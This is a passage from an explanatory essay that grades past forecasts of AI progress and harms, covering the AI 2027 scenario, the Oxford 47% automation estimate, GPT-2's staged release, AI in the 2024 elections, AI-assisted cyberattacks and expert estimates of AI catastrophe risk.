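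The biggest error was the scenario's projection that many more Americans would treat AI as an important issue. The survey used to measure this showed no rise. Participants in the AI Digest survey also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. People who fear future AI apparently overestimated how quickly others would share that fear.

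Authors who grade their own forecast have an interest in the result, and they also choose how to average it. In February, other averaging methods gave figures from 58% to 84%. But FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had found the scenario far-fetched in 2025, wrote a year later that many of the scenario's predictions seemed "scarily close to our reality". The staff had expected research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and governments to slow things down more.

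The scenario was roughly right about 2025, but its forecasters lengthened their timelines for later developments during that year and shortened them again in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* made similar projections. According to a scorecard published two years later, AI companies' revenue was well behind the $100 billion a year he had sketched, and his forecast of AGI by 2027 was still unresolved. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, by contrast, underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to bring in a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion.

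### Harms that people predicted

Three of four well-known warnings about harm had not come true on the scale people feared by December 2026.

| Feared harm | Date | Claim | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation of jobs | 2013 | 47% of US jobs are at high risk of automation | "Perhaps a decade or two" | No mass unemployment |
| Misuse of GPT-2 | February 2019 | The full model could help people to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse | None | OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 |
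| AI fakes in elections | January 2024 | False information, much of it made with AI, is the most severe global risk | 2026 | Many fakes, but little evidence that they decided an election |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | January 2024 | AI will almost certainly make attacks more frequent and more damaging | 2026 | A marked rise, mainly from September 2026 |

#### The 47%

The first figure comes from *The Future of Employment*, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether 70 occupations could be automated. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations, and called those above 70% "high risk". The 47% is the share of American workers in high-risk occupations.

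Frey and Osborne estimated that technology might be able to do 47% of American jobs. They did not predict that this many workers would lose their jobs, and they said that wages, regulation and public resistance would affect how much of the technology employers adopted, so low unemployment doesn't refute them. Their method treated each occupation as a single unit. In 2016, Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked at the separate tasks within each job and put the American figure at 9%.

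The 2013 Oxford estimates look weaker as a forecast of which work AI would learn first. They gave software developers and writers about a 4% chance of automation and truck drivers 79%. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, while nearly all trucks still have drivers.

#### GPT-2 and the 2024 elections

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019 but at first released only a small version because it feared people would misuse the full one. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The warning was about what the model could help people do, so the lack of strong evidence doesn't show that it was false. Later models can write convincing spam and fake news at little cost, so the warning was early for those abilities.

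Before the 2024 elections, the World Economic Forum surveyed about 1,500 experts, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Some fakes did appear, such as calls in January that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. But Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections and found that half were not meant to deceive, and that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

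The cases studied came from public reports, so they would not include fakes that spread only in private messages. Nobody can rerun an election without the fakes to compare the results. The evidence is good enough to reject the prediction that AI would overwhelm the 2024 elections, but not to show that it changed no votes.

#### Cyberattacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made the most accurate of the four predictions. In January 2024 it said that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). However, those losses include ordinary fraud, so we can't tell how much AI contributed.

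The clearest rise came after the two years had ended. In November 2026 the same agency reported "a marked rise" in attacks with AI agents since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, though it is uncertain how many involved AI (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*).

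Cheap open models and illicitly resold access to better ones had made these abilities available to more criminals. The British agency said that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. Researchers led by Miles Brundage had warned in 2018 that AI would make attacks cheaper within about five years. By 2026 that warning matched news reports, though a sceptic could have called it exaggerated in 2023.

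### Which forecasts people remember

Famous forecasts are not a representative sample. People still quote Simon because he was so badly wrong, and anyone who correctly predicted olympiad gold for 2025 will be quoted for being right. Few remember the many predictions that were roughly right or off by a year or two. People can cite the failures to dismiss fear of future AI, or the surprises to encourage it.

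Tournaments reduce this problem but don't remove it. The organisers choose the questions beforehand and keep everyone's answers, but only 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had outcomes when the institute reviewed them, and those were necessarily short-term. On those 38, individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended the existing trend. This gives some support to extrapolation, although the formula benefited from questions about things that change slowly.

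Projections of harm are also hard to judge because a warning can prevent the harm it predicts. Twenty technology companies agreed in February 2024 to act against deceptive AI content in elections. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. Without such measures, there might have been many more fakes.

We can credit preparation with preventing harm only if we know what happened without it, and GPT-2 is a rare case where we do. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full model, two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of it, and no wave of fake news followed. This was probably because the model wrote too poorly to be of much use to propagandists, who could already hire people, and not because of OpenAI's caution.

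### Ability, harm and public fear

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have been more accurate than forecasts of its harms, although four famous predictions of harm are too few to measure the difference. The AI Digest survey gives a fairer comparison because the same people forecast both. They were close on most benchmarks but less accurate about AI's effects, and their errors did not always come from being too alarmed. For example, they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which it did. That rating covers what a model could help someone do, not actual attacks.

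This makes "AI can't do that yet" a weak reason for the public not to worry. It would have been a good answer to Minsky's 1970 forecast, but since 2021 it has repeatedly been proved wrong within a year or two. However, people who expect harm as soon as AI can cause it have usually been too early, because new abilities take time to come into wide use. A programmer in 2024 would have been right to fear that AI would soon write most of a laboratory's code, but wrong to conclude that programmers would be out of work by 2026.

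The most frightening forecasts can't be checked yet, because none has reached its deadline. The record of earlier projections also doesn't show whom to trust about them. In the 2022 tournament, people who predicted the near future accurately and people who predicted it badly were about equally worried about human extinction.

Forecasters who study AI are in some respects more worried than the public. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

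The experts' estimates for larger disasters depended heavily on how fast AI improves. They gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. In recent years, forecasters have underestimated the speed of progress more often than anything else. If they are doing so again, they are giving too much weight to the slow-progress scenario.
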